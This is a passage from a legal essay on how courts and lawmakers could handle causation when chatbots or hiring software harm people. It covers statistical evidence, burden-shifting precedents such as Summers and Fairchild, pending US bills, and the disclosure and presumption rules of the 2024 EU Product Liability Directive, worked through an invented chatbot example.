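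### The bus that nobody identified

Suppose a claimant has no transcript but can show that the chatbot more than doubled the risk. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a court should let such a claimant win on statistics alone. Their standard example is the Blue Bus case, based on the Massachusetts case *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A carelessly driven bus injures Sal, who doesn't see its color. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. That seems to make it 80% likely that a blue bus hit him, but most people think the company should not have to pay on this evidence. They would think it should pay if a witness testified that the bus was blue, even if the witness were right only 80% of the time.

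The philosopher Judith Thomson explained the difference by asking what produced the evidence. If a blue bus hit Sal, the witness says "blue" because of that bus, whereas the company's market share would be 80% whichever bus hit him. Thomson therefore wanted individualised evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did to this victim.

Sridharan describes two rival explanations. David Enoch and his co-authors object that a court relying on market share would blame the blue company even if a grey bus had hit Sal, so a correct verdict would be a matter of luck. Martin Smith points out that if the witness turns out to be wrong, we want to know why, whereas nobody needs an explanation when a grey bus has an accident, since 20% of the buses are grey.

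Sridharan objects that all three theories would also rule out evidence that courts routinely accept in toxic tort cases, such as relative risks and differential etiology. A relative risk is a statistic. He argues that differential etiology is statistical too, because the doctor doesn't trace how the chemical caused the illness and only offers evidence against other causes. The doctor would have given the same testimony if the illness had come from one of the rare causes that the doctor left out.

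His own explanation is that the doctor answers the court's question of whether the product probably caused this illness. The judge has checked the doctor's method, and the defendant can cross-examine. Jurors who hear only about market share have to assume the rest, for example that blue buses run on that street, that no bus came from out of town and that the blue company's drivers are no better trained than the grey company's. Nobody has tested those assumptions in court. The claimant may also have chosen whichever statistic looked best.

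This is a good account of why courts treat the two kinds of evidence differently, but it doesn't fully explain why the doctor's evidence is better. Sridharan himself says that testimony from an expert who had only the market share, or only proof of general causation, should not be enough, so the expert's status cannot be the whole explanation. The doctor adds that this patient did not use drugs, had not stopped her medication and had no earlier episodes. These facts may fall short of Thomson's test, but they place the patient in a smaller group where the odds are different.

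Thomson's test is hard to meet even with a complete transcript. The log exists because the chatbot wrote those messages, so it is individualised evidence that the patient was exposed to them. But the log would be the same if she would have gone to hospital anyway. Evidence that the messages affected her comes closer to what Thomson wanted. If the chatbot invented a name for a secret organisation, and the patient used that name when she told the admitting doctor why she was afraid, the hospital record contains something that came from the chatbot. This still doesn't prove that she would otherwise have stayed well, since an illness already under way might have taken its content from whatever she was reading.

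### A claimant with no logs

Some claimants will have no transcript through no fault of their own. Relatives may not know the password, or the police may have the phone. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son's case is among the 33 in San Francisco, told reporters that the family had no information for three months while Lebanese investigators examined the boy's devices. A job applicant rejected by software never had a log, because the employer and its supplier hold the records.

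Such a claimant must first prove exposure with other evidence, such as bills, company emails, screenshots or friends' memories. After that, the group figure matters much more. With a relative risk of 1.3 and 80 unexplained background admissions, even a perfect differential etiology raises her probability of causation only to 43%, so she loses.

With a relative risk of 2.5, she starts at 60%, and the same differential etiology raises this to 300 ÷ 380, or 79%. She has a reasonable case in most American courts if they accept her experts. Relying on the 60% alone, without the doctor's evidence, would be risky. Sridharan examined the rulings that lawyers usually cite for the idea that a doubled risk is enough by itself, and found that the courts rarely applied it. In *Allison* and *Daubert*, the relative risk was too low for the question to arise. In *Manko v. United States* (1986), a swine flu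 vaccine case, the court said that a relative risk above 2 would be enough, but adjusted the figure because the man had had a viral illness that could also have caused his condition.

Sridharan thinks a court should reject the bare 60% even if an expert presents it. But if the maker had deleted the logs, the claimant would lose under that rule because nobody could say more about her, and the maker would benefit from having destroyed the best evidence. Sridharan's point about chosen statistics suggests a fairer approach. A court can reasonably be suspicious of a claimant who could have downloaded her conversations and did not, since she may have left out something unhelpful. If only the maker could have kept them, the court should be suspicious of the maker instead.

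## Shifting the burden of proof to the developer

A court can act on that suspicion by shifting the burden of proof to the developer. Normally the claimant loses if the evidence on causation is inconclusive. When the burden shifts, the developer loses instead. Judges, legislators and academics have tried or proposed this, but they don't always mean the same thing by it.

### What a court can shift

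A law can shift the burden of production to the developer, who must then offer some evidence on a point or lose on it. It can also shift the burden of persuasion, which requires the developer to convince the court and means the developer loses if the court remains undecided. Alternatively, a law can drop the but-for test and hold the developer liable based on proof of something easier to establish, such as that it raised the risk.

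| What changes | A typical trigger | How the maker can escape |
|---|---|---|
| The maker must produce evidence | A careless act that tends to cause this kind of harm | By offering credible evidence of another cause, after which the claimant has to persuade the court as usual |
| The maker must disprove causation | Carelessness that also left the claimant without evidence | By proving that the harm would probably have happened anyway |
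| Another test replaces causation | Proof that the maker raised the risk, or never tested for it | By proving that it did not raise the risk, or that it did test |

Suppose all 260 of the invented chatbot's patients prove the maker was careless. If the maker then only has to produce evidence, it can submit a population study with a relative risk of 1.3. On the simple reading, the probability that the chatbot caused any one claimant's harm is then 23% again, and they all lose. But a maker with no such study or other evidence would lose all 260 cases.

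The same study might satisfy a duty to disprove causation, even though that duty seems much harsher. The maker has to show that the chatbot probably did not cause the admission, and on the simple reading the probability that it did not is 200 ÷ 260, or 77%. A court that accepted the group figure as proof would find for the maker in every case.

The maker's argument has two problems. First, the 23% holds only if the chatbot prevented no admissions. Uncertainty about that hurts whichever side has the burden of proof, so a maker with the burden would have to show that the chatbot prevented fewer than 70. Second, a court that won't let a claimant win on a 60% probability alone should not let a maker win on a 77% probability alone. The maker would then need evidence about each patient, and if it could not disprove causation for any of them, it would pay for all 260 admissions instead of the 60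 it caused.

If courts replace the but-for test with a test of increased risk, they reach the same total more directly. All 260 patients win because the chatbot raised the risk, and evidence that a particular patient would have gone to hospital anyway no longer matters.

The overpayment is largest when the effect is smallest:

Cases paid for ÷ cases caused = RR ÷ (RR − 1)

At a relative risk of 2.5, the developer pays for 1.7 admissions for every one it caused. At 1.3 it pays for 4.3, and at 1.1 it pays for 11.

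### Careless hunters and careless employers

The best-known American case on shifting the burden is *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two men hunting quail carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. Each hunter had a 50% chance of having caused the injury, so under the ordinary rule neither would have been liable. The California Supreme Court required each of them to prove that the pellet was not his, and held both liable because neither could.

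In *Summers*, the court knew that one of two careless men had caused the injury, but not which one. Whichever it was, a careless person ought to pay. For the chatbot's patients, the other possible cause is whatever puts 200 people in a million in hospital in an ordinary year, and they cannot sue anyone for that. *Summers* would help a patient who had used two companies' chatbots, if both had carelessly encouraged the same delusion and he could prove that one or the other had caused his breakdown. Market-share liability extends the idea to many manufacturers of the same product.

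*Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), the source of the British rule applied in *Sienkiewicz*, looks more promising. Several men developed mesothelioma after breathing asbestos dust while working for a series of careless employers. Doctors could not tell which employer's dust had started the disease. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that each employer was liable because it had materially increased the risk.

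As in *Fairchild*, the chatbot increased a risk, and nobody can identify the 60 patients. But in *Fairchild* the harm very probably came from careless employers. The House of Lords also approved the result in *Wilsher v. Essex* (1988), in which a premature baby lost most of his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen. There were four other possible causes, all conditions common in premature babies. The Lords refused to infer causation just because the doctors had added one more risk, and ordered a new trial.

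A breakdown that could have come from a chatbot, lost sleep or inherited illness is much closer to *Wilsher*. *Sienkiewicz* did apply the rule where the other possible cause was a background risk, but that risk also came from asbestos. If everyone with the relative risk in that case, 1.18, sued and won, employers would pay for about 6.6 cases for each one they had caused. In *Barker v. Corus* the Lords tried to soften the rule by limiting each employer to a share of the damages.

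### When the carelessness removes the evidence

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan cites as an example of a full reversal, is a better precedent for some chatbot claims. A father and his young son drowned in a California motel pool. The motel had no lifeguard and no sign warning guests of this, and nobody saw what happened. The court made the motel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths, based on how blameworthy the motel was and how hard it would otherwise be for the family to prove causation.

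A lifeguard might have saved the two swimmers and would also have been a witness, so the motel's carelessness created the gap in the evidence. A maker that carelessly deletes the conversations of a user it knows to be in crisis creates the same kind of gap. It seems fair to make that maker prove that the user would have gone to hospital anyway. The argument doesn't work when the logs exist but don't settle the question, as with many of the 260.

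Under Judge Calabresi's reasoning in *Zuchowicz*, the case about the double dose, the burden shifts on a different condition: the harm must be the kind whose risk made the conduct careless. The defendant can still answer with evidence that the carelessness made no difference. The chatbot's maker would point to the 220 patients whom the missing safeguard would not have helped. A jury could still find for a patient with a damning transcript, but it should consider that figure.

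### When statistics shift the burden in hiring

American employment law already has a way to use group statistics in deciding individual awards. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government sued a trucking company that gave its long-distance driving jobs, which paid the best, almost entirely to white men. About 5% of the company's employees were Black, but only 8 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers were. The government also presented more than 40 specific instances of discrimination.

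The Supreme Court approved a trial in two stages. The government first has to prove that discrimination against a group was the employer's regular practice, and statistics can be a large part of that proof. The court then presumes that each unsuccessful applicant from that group was a victim, unless the employer proves that it had a lawful reason for turning that person down.

Suppose that 10,000 women applied through the hypothetical hiring program, which shortlisted 1% of women instead of the 5% a fair version would have chosen. The program shortlisted 100 of them and rejected 9,900, including 400 whom the fair version would have shortlisted. Each rejected woman therefore has about a 4% probability of causation. They would all lose under the ordinary rule, but all 9,900 would win under *Teamsters* if the employer couldn't rebut the presumption.

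This looks far worse than paying for 260 admissions instead of 60, but an employer can rebut the presumption much more easily. It can run the same applications through a corrected program and see who makes the shortlist. A job application stays the same whatever the program does with it, whereas a patient might have reacted differently to a better chatbot reply. The number of vacancies also limits the total. Courts have sometimes calculated the pay lost on the available jobs and divided it among a larger group of possible victims.

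*Mobley v. Workday* may test how far this approach extends to AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and never got one. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated. A year later, a hearing report from the New York State Senate (2026) still described the case as a suit "alleging discrimination".

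A court might not apply the *Teamsters* presumption to Workday. The trucking company had discriminated deliberately, whereas the age claim that the judge let proceed concerns the software's effects. Workday is also a supplier, so the reasons for a particular rejection may be in the files of one of its many customers. Workday told the court that its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. If a court made Workday justify each rejection, the company would probably have to settle, whether or not its software was unfair.

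### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that the ordinary rule rewards manufacturers for not studying their products. A long-term safety study is expensive, and a bad result gives claimants the proof they need. Without one, claimants usually can't prove causation. Wagner proposed a presumption of causation against manufacturers that had skipped basic safety testing.

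Margaret Berger went further in *Eliminating General Causation*, published the same year. She proposed holding a company liable for failing to develop and share important information about a product's risks, without requiring the claimant to prove that the product can cause the harm. In her view, a company does wrong when it exposes people to a risk it has not properly investigated, regardless of later scientific findings.

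Suppose that the invented chatbot's maker has never studied admissions and doesn't know whether the true number is 200, 260 or 500. All the patients sue, and the courts apply the doubling rule. Under the alternative rule, they presume causation unless the maker has done a good study. The table shows how many claims the maker would pay:

| True number of admissions | Ordinary rule, no study | Ordinary rule, good study | Presumption, no study | Presumption, good study |
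|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no harm) | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 260 | 0 | 0 | 260 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Under the ordinary rule, a study can only cost the developer money, whereas under the presumption it can only save the developer money, apart from the cost of the study itself. The presumption would also probably give claimants and regulators their first reliable figures.

The top row is the difficult case, because a developer that did no study would pay for 200 admissions even though its chatbot had harmed nobody. This payment is easier to defend as a penalty for failing to test than as compensation, and a fine would penalise the developer without giving money to people it had not injured. Berger's reasoning is more persuasive when applied to a developer with millions of users and early warnings of harm than to a small company with neither.

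Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers may have even stronger reasons than other manufacturers to avoid creating evidence. Carmakers and chemical companies face regulators who can demand tests or disclosure, but he sees no comparable regime for AI. A developer that tests creates a record that could help prove causation, and could also face punitive damages for knowing about the danger.

He adds that causation rules can influence how a developer releases a model. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can log who used it and for what. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can run a copy and the developer will have no record of it. Victims of a cyberattack may then be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights, the more dangerous form of release, can therefore lower the developer's risk of being held liable.

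Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would make this worse. Under negligence law, a court could find that a developer was careless to publish dangerous weights without good reason. Strict liability would remove that risk, which offsets the advantage of leaving no records. He is right about the incentive, but shifting the burden of proof could remove it. If a developer published weights when it had good reason to expect serious misuse, a court could require it to prove that the attacker used something else. This should not apply to every open release, because many developers publish models for good reasons, and a developer can't keep records on computers it doesn't control.

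Some scholars would leave the burden of proof on claimants but change what counts as proof. In *Aerotoxic Syndrome and the Future of Toxic Tort Law*, Brown discusses flight crews who blame contaminated cabin air for their illnesses. She wants courts to let claimants combine population studies, where they exist, with toxicology, plausible mechanisms and clinical evidence. She accepts that courts could endorse weak science too early, but points out that rejecting valid claims leaves people exposed and reduces the incentive to do more research. Her approach would help chatbot users prove general causation before a large study exists, but it would not by itself help a patient whose probability of causation is 23%.

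### What the American bills would change

The New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025) was the clearest attempt to shift the burden of proving causation. It covered AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, and let people sue over violations of duties such as warning applicants about the software. If the defendant asked the court to dismiss the suit, the court had to presume that the system broke the law and that "such violation caused the harm or harms alleged". The defendant could rebut this only with "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than "more likely than not". An audit could help rebut the presumption but was not enough by itself.

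The Business Council (2026), an employers' group, called this "guilty until proven innocent". That exaggerates, because the presumption applied only to a motion to dismiss, an early stage at which courts already assume the claimant's factual allegations are true. It would have saved some thinly argued complaints from dismissal, but the claimant would still have had to prove causation at trial. If the presumption had lasted until the verdict, the high standard would have mattered much more, because a developer whose figure was only 77% might well have failed to meet it.

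The Senate passed the bill in June 2025, but it died in the Assembly in January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*. The Senate revived it and sent an amended version to the Assembly in June 2026. The summary in BillTrack50's *NY S01169* now mentions enforcement only by the attorney general, which suggests the amended bill drops the private lawsuits and the presumption.

The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5870* (2025) is narrower. It lists facts that would be "prima facie evidence" that an AI owner's wrongdoing caused a suicide, which is enough to support a finding unless the owner answers it. The person must have written to the system about suicide, and the owner must have known, or had reason to know, of the danger. The system must have "caused or aided" the suicide by giving instructions, encouraging it or failing to refer the person to the national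 suicide hotline.

That last condition is confusing. If the family has to prove that the system caused or aided the suicide before it gets the presumption, the presumption adds little. It adds much more if a missing referral automatically counts as aid, because many people who die by suicide might have mentioned suicide to a chatbot without being influenced by the reply. FastDemocracy's *SB 5870* shows no progress after the bill went to a committee in January 2026. Washington instead enacted a law on companion chatbots in March (BillTrack50's *WA HB2225*).

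The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would let a court infer that a defect caused the harm "without proof of a specific defect" if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely due to other causes. This would help someone whose driverless car steered into a parked lorry, but not the 260 patients, because most psychiatric admissions do not result from a defective chatbot.

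Other proposals remove the need to prove carelessness but leave causation with the claimant:

- Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), an AI system must have "factually and proximately caused" the injury. The bill does contain a presumption, but it concerns what mental state to attribute to the system.
- Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, would make a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user", even if it had taken all reasonable care. They would also let users download their chat logs, which could help a claimant more than the liability rule. But this covers only logs that the provider has kept, and the draft sets a maximum period for keeping them and no general minimum.
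- A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would impose strict liability on a chatbot company that breaks certain safety rules if a minor's self-harm results "in whole or in part" from its chatbot. Those words make it clear that the chatbot need not be the only cause, but the self-harm must still result from it.

California has already enacted a more limited change. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, but still lets them present evidence on causation.

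The most ambitious liability proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, including at least 100 deaths, or substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people. The bill would add up separate cases over 12 months, whereas California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. The institute's accompanying summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see".

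Suppose the invented chatbot had 10 million users and the same rates, and therefore caused 600 of 2,600 admissions. If psychiatric illness counts toward the threshold of 500, a population study could show that the chatbot had passed it. But the bill does not presume which patients are among the 600, so the probability that the chatbot caused any given patient's admission would still be 23%. The victims would no longer need evidence from inside the developer's laboratory, but they still could not show what would have happened to each of them without the chatbot.

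### What paying for 260 admissions would do

Suppose each admission leads to $50,000 in damages. The original chatbot with a million users caused 60 admissions, so it did $3 million of harm. If the maker can't disprove causation for any of the admissions, it pays $13 million.

This gives the maker the right incentive to add the safeguard. If liability doesn't depend on carelessness, the safeguard reduces the number of admissions the maker pays for from 260 to 220. That saves the maker $2 million, which is exactly the harm the safeguard prevents. Under the ordinary rule, the maker pays no damages with or without the safeguard.

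But the extra $10 million could make the maker withdraw a chatbot whose benefits are much greater than the harm it causes. It could also lead the maker to turn away users with a psychiatric history. If the chatbot raises everyone's risk by 30%, the 5% of users with such a history account for 130 of the 260 admissions. Turning them away would halve the maker's bill but prevent only 30 admissions. The other 100 would happen anyway, and people with a psychiatric history who found the chatbot useful would lose it.

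Fully reversing the burden of proof is hardest to justify when the harm is common even without the AI system and the system adds little to it. Reversal makes more sense when the developer has destroyed the evidence or can easily investigate each case, as an employer often can.

### Caps, thresholds and safe harbours

A legislature could reverse the burden of proof and avoid the $13 million bill by capping awards, but a cap on the total can remove the incentive to be careful. If the maker never pays more than $5 million, it pays the same with or without the safeguard, because the damages for 220 admissions also exceed the cap. Ramakrishnan describes a similar problem with bankruptcy. Under strict liability, a company worth less than $1 trillion has little reason to choose a release that risks $1 trillion of damage over a more profitable one that risks $5 trillion, because it can't lose more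 than it has.

Capping each award at about $11,500 would work better, because the maker would then pay the 260 patients $3 million in total, which matches the harm. But that cap is 23% of full damages, so the legislature might as well adopt proportional liability openly.

Another option is to require a minimum increase in risk before the burden shifts. The chatbot's relative risk of 1.3 would meet a threshold of 1.2 but not one of 1.5. As with the doubling rule, a small change in the estimate would decide hundreds of claims, but a threshold is still useful for excluding weak evidence. A court could require the whole confidence interval to be above 1, as it is for the invented study (1.08 to 1.56), and ask whether the researchers had dealt with confounding. Otherwise the maker of the harmless chatbot that attracted distressed users could have to pay for 260 admissions that the chatbot did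 not cause.

A safe harbour would protect developers that test their products properly. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), a bill on AI product liability, a court would presume that a system is not defective if the developer had documented its testing "consistent with industry best practices", reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible and disclosed them. The claimant would have to prove causation whether or not this presumption applied. A law that shifted that burden to developers could include a similar safe harbour, so that only developers that had failed to test would have to disprove causation.

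The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a test. Developers can check before release how a chatbot replies to someone with delusions, but this doesn't show how many users will go to hospital. If any population study counted as a test, a developer could run one with 100,000 people in each group, which would have about a six-in-seven chance of missing the hypothetical chatbot's effect. If the study missed it, the developer would have both a reassuring result and legal protection.

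The law would therefore have to specify how small an effect the study must be able to detect. Detecting the invented chatbot's effect would take about a million people in each group. A start-up with 50,000 users would expect ten background admissions a year and three extra ones, so it could not meet that standard alone. It would have to join a study with other developers, or the law would have to exempt it.

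## Disclosure and presumptions under the EU Product Liability Directive

European lawmakers have chosen a milder shift in the burden of proof. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. Both laws impose strict liability for defective products, and both require the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. To help the injured person, the new directive adds that a court can order the maker to hand over its records and, in some situations, must presume the defect or the link.

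### Software, psychological harm and the starting date

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its new definition of a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that this applies whether the software runs on a phone, in the cloud or as a service. They also treat AI providers as manufacturers. This largely settles for Europe whether AI software is a product, which OpenAI and the families are still arguing about in San Francisco.

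A chatbot's maker might argue that its replies are only information, which is not a product under the directive. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The argument is weaker for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because the software produces the reply as it runs. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

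Damage includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, the condition must affect the person's general state of health and could require treatment. An emergency psychiatric admission should normally qualify, but a few bad days after an upsetting conversation would not. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not count by themselves, so the women the hypothetical hiring program rejected cannot claim under the directive.

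The new rules cover products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. A chatbot launched in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update modifies it substantially. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and if it also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

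In the earlier example, the relative risk rose from 1.1 to 1.5 when the maker replaced its model on 1 July. The maker could still argue that it had always planned the replacement and had assessed it from the start. If a court agreed, patients who fell ill after the replacement could use neither the new disclosure rules nor the presumptions.

### Which countries have adopted it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 countries by the law firm Reed Smith, found in the summer of 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

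Germany has since joined the first group, which now includes at least four countries. The German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog post by an Austrian software developer (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

If an EU member state misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, a claimant there normally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

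### Asking for the maker's records

Suppose the invented chatbot enters the German market in 2027. One of its 260 patients is the man whose chatbot agreed that his neighbours were spying on him. He has a hospital report, a few screenshots and a population study with a relative risk of 1.3, but he has lost access to his account.

Under Article 9, the claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The evidence he already has should be enough, because plausibility is a much lower standard than proof. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include his conversations, the dates of each model version, the hidden instructions, the safety tests and the results of any holdout trial.

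The disclosure duty is a big change in several European countries. According to Reed Smith, the Belgian government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond Belgium's existing rules on producing documents. In many member states, a company's messages to its in-house lawyers are not privileged, so a claimant may be able to obtain those too.

The court can require the maker to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. For example, the maker might have to produce a table showing how often each model version endorsed delusions in conversations its filters had flagged. But the court could hardly require a population study, since the maker does not hold the hospital records. Rerunning the patient's messages through the old model is a borderline case, because the maker has the model but the test would generate new replies instead of organising old ones.

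EU countries already differ on whether courts can order companies to compile new documents. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft law expressly allows this. Finland's draft lets courts decide only how a company presents existing evidence, and rules out fines for companies that refuse.

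Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may attend a hearing. The maker can also ask the patient for his psychiatric records and his conversations with other chatbots. Article 9 does not cover evidence held by third parties, such as a hospital, or deleted conversations that the maker no longer has.

### When the court presumes a defect

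A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings alone can't make an unsafe product safe. But a later, better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so the patient needs more evidence than the maker's later addition of a safeguard.

Article 10(2) gives him three ways to have the defect presumed:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires.
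- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals include a missing logging function, if the law requires one.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. This suits someone whose car steered into a parked lorry, but not the patient, who would have to prove first that the malfunction put him in hospital.

None of these creates a presumption of causation. A maker that refuses to hand over the transcript may therefore lose on the defect and still argue that he would have gone to hospital anyway. That seems too lenient, because the transcript is often the best evidence about causation as well. The directive leaves penalties for refusing disclosure to national law, so a country could let its courts draw conclusions about causation from the refusal.

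*Boston Scientific* (2015) makes it easier to prove a defect when many people have the same product. The company had found that a seal in some of its pacemakers could wear out and drain the battery early, and it recommended replacing them. German health insurers wanted the company to pay for the operations, although nobody had shown that those pacemakers were faulty. The Court of Justice held that a court may treat every device in a series with a potential defect as defective, and that the cost of a necessary replacement operation counts as damage.

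The new directive's recitals adopt the idea. It fits software well, because everyone using the same model version has the same product. If one patient proves that a version was defective, the others should not have to prove it again. An important part of the court's reasoning was the level of safety people are entitled to expect from a pacemaker, and the maker could reply that they are entitled to expect far less from a chat app.

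Even if the ruling applies to chatbots, it helps the 260 patients prove only that the chatbot was defective. Causation is harder to show for them than for the pacemaker patients, who had their operations because of the suspected defect.

### Can a common illness be typical of a defect?

The patient has to link his hospital admission to the defect, not just to the chatbot. If the defect is the missing safeguard, the probability of causation is only 15%. He would prefer to argue that the whole chatbot was unsafe, which raises the probability to 23%. The maker will surely contest that, and even 23% is too low for him to win.

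Article 10(3) could make up for the missing proof of causation. Once the claimant has established the defect, the court must presume the causal link if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". That phrase can be read in two quite different ways.

One test is whether the defect typically causes this sort of damage. A chatbot that endorses delusions is likely to cause psychiatric crises and very unlikely to cause broken legs, so all 260 patients would get the presumption. The other test is whether this sort of damage typically comes from the defect. Asbestosis would pass this test in a claim about asbestos, but a psychiatric admission would fail it in a claim about a chatbot, because most such admissions have other causes.

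The article's wording favors the patient, since an event can be consistent with a defect without usually resulting from it. The recital is stricter and requires damage that the defect has "typically caused", judged mainly from similar cases. If courts follow the article's broader wording, the maker has to disprove causation in all 260 cases, and the presumption becomes almost as strong as a full reversal of the burden of proof.

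A sensible compromise would define the kind of damage more narrowly. If the court looks only at admissions for psychosis, the earlier breakdown by diagnosis gives 50 excess cases out of 90, or 56%. If it looks only at patients whose chatbot suggested the delusion first, the chatbot harmed 30 out of 50, or 60%. A court could reasonably call either kind of damage typical. But a lawyer can keep redefining the damage until the percentage looks good, so the definition should be based on what the defect does, not on one claimant's file.

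The first claimants will have few similar cases to cite. The directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their higher courts and requires the Commission to collect them in a public database. The database will not include settlements, and most of the American social media cases that came close to trial were settled.

### Is 23% "likely"?

Article 10(4) applies to claimants who still can't prove their case after disclosure. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and if the defect or link is at least likely.

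The patient has a good argument that causation is excessively difficult to prove. The recitals' examples include machine learning, the link between a medicine and an illness, and links that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The patient must give reasons for the difficulty but does not have to prove it. The maker could object that the difficulty does not come from complexity, because even someone who understood every part of the model could not tell which 60 patients it had harmed. That objection should probably fail, because the medicine example describes much the same problem. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may go further than the directive permits.

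The harder condition is that the link must be likely. In Germany, a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact to a degree that leaves no reasonable doubt in practice, so a threshold of 51% would help claimants a great deal. In Ireland, the ordinary civil standard is already more likely than not, so the rule would do nothing for claimants if "likely" also meant more than 50%. This suggests a lower threshold. The directive also uses "likely" for what claimants must show but "probable" for one of the maker's defences. This is weaker evidence for a lower threshold, because "probable" was already in the 1985 law.

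Still, 23% is hard to call likely when the odds are more than three to one against it. The recitals reject a full reversal of the burden of proof, and accepting the bare group figure would come close to one. The earlier invented transcript evidence shows what different thresholds would do if the maker could not rebut any of the presumptions:

| What the court accepts as "likely" | Patients who get the presumption | Harmed by the chatbot | Not harmed by it | Harmed patients left out | Wrong results |
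|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group figure of 23% | 260 | 60 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| At least one in three, after reading the transcript | 144 | 54 | 90 | 6 | 96 |
| More than 50%, after reading the transcript | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The 144 are the patients who discussed their delusion with the chatbot, which raises to 38% the probability that it caused their admission. The meaning of "likely" matters most for these patients. A lower threshold would cover nearly everyone the chatbot harmed, but it would also make the maker pay for 90 admissions the chatbot did not cause. The patient whose chatbot agreed about his neighbours is in this group, so a German court could reasonably decide his case either way.

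### What *Sanofi Pasteur* allows

An older ruling helps with both presumptions. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a Frenchman had his third hepatitis B vaccine injection in July 1999 and developed the first symptoms of multiple sclerosis the next month. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease. His family relied on the timing, his previous good health, the lack of a family history of the disease and the number of similar reports.

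The Court of Justice held that a national court may find a defect and a causal link on such evidence if it is serious, specific and consistent. Requiring scientific certainty would make it too hard for injured people to claim. But the court barred any rule under which a fixed list of facts always proves causation. A judge has to consider all the evidence, including the maker's, and might find for the claimant if the vaccine is the most plausible explanation for the disease.

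Under this ruling, the chatbot's patients do not have to wait for a study of two million people. The ruling also counts against the broad reading of Article 10(3), because inferring causation just from the fact that a patient used the chatbot and then had a breakdown is very close to the automatic proof that the court prohibited. The ruling interpreted the 1985 law, but the new directive keeps the same basic burden of proof.

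The man would have a weaker case than the vaccine patient in *Sanofi Pasteur* on the same kinds of evidence. He has a family history of psychosis, the timing proves little because he used the chatbot every day, and reports of similar cases prove little because the chatbot attracts distressed people. His best evidence is his transcript, and he might need Article 9 to get it.

### What could rebut the presumption

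Article 10(5) lets the maker rebut any of these presumptions. The maker can also dispute whether the conditions for a presumption are met, for instance by arguing that its records had made the case easy enough to prove.

The maker's obvious evidence for a rebuttal is again the population study, with its 77% probability in the maker's favor. The directive does not specify how strong a rebuttal must be. German procedural law generally requires proof of the opposite, so 77% would probably not be enough there, while a court with a lower standard might accept it. If courts everywhere accept it, Article 10(3) achieves nothing for common illnesses with a relative risk below 2. It would be better to require evidence about the individual as well.

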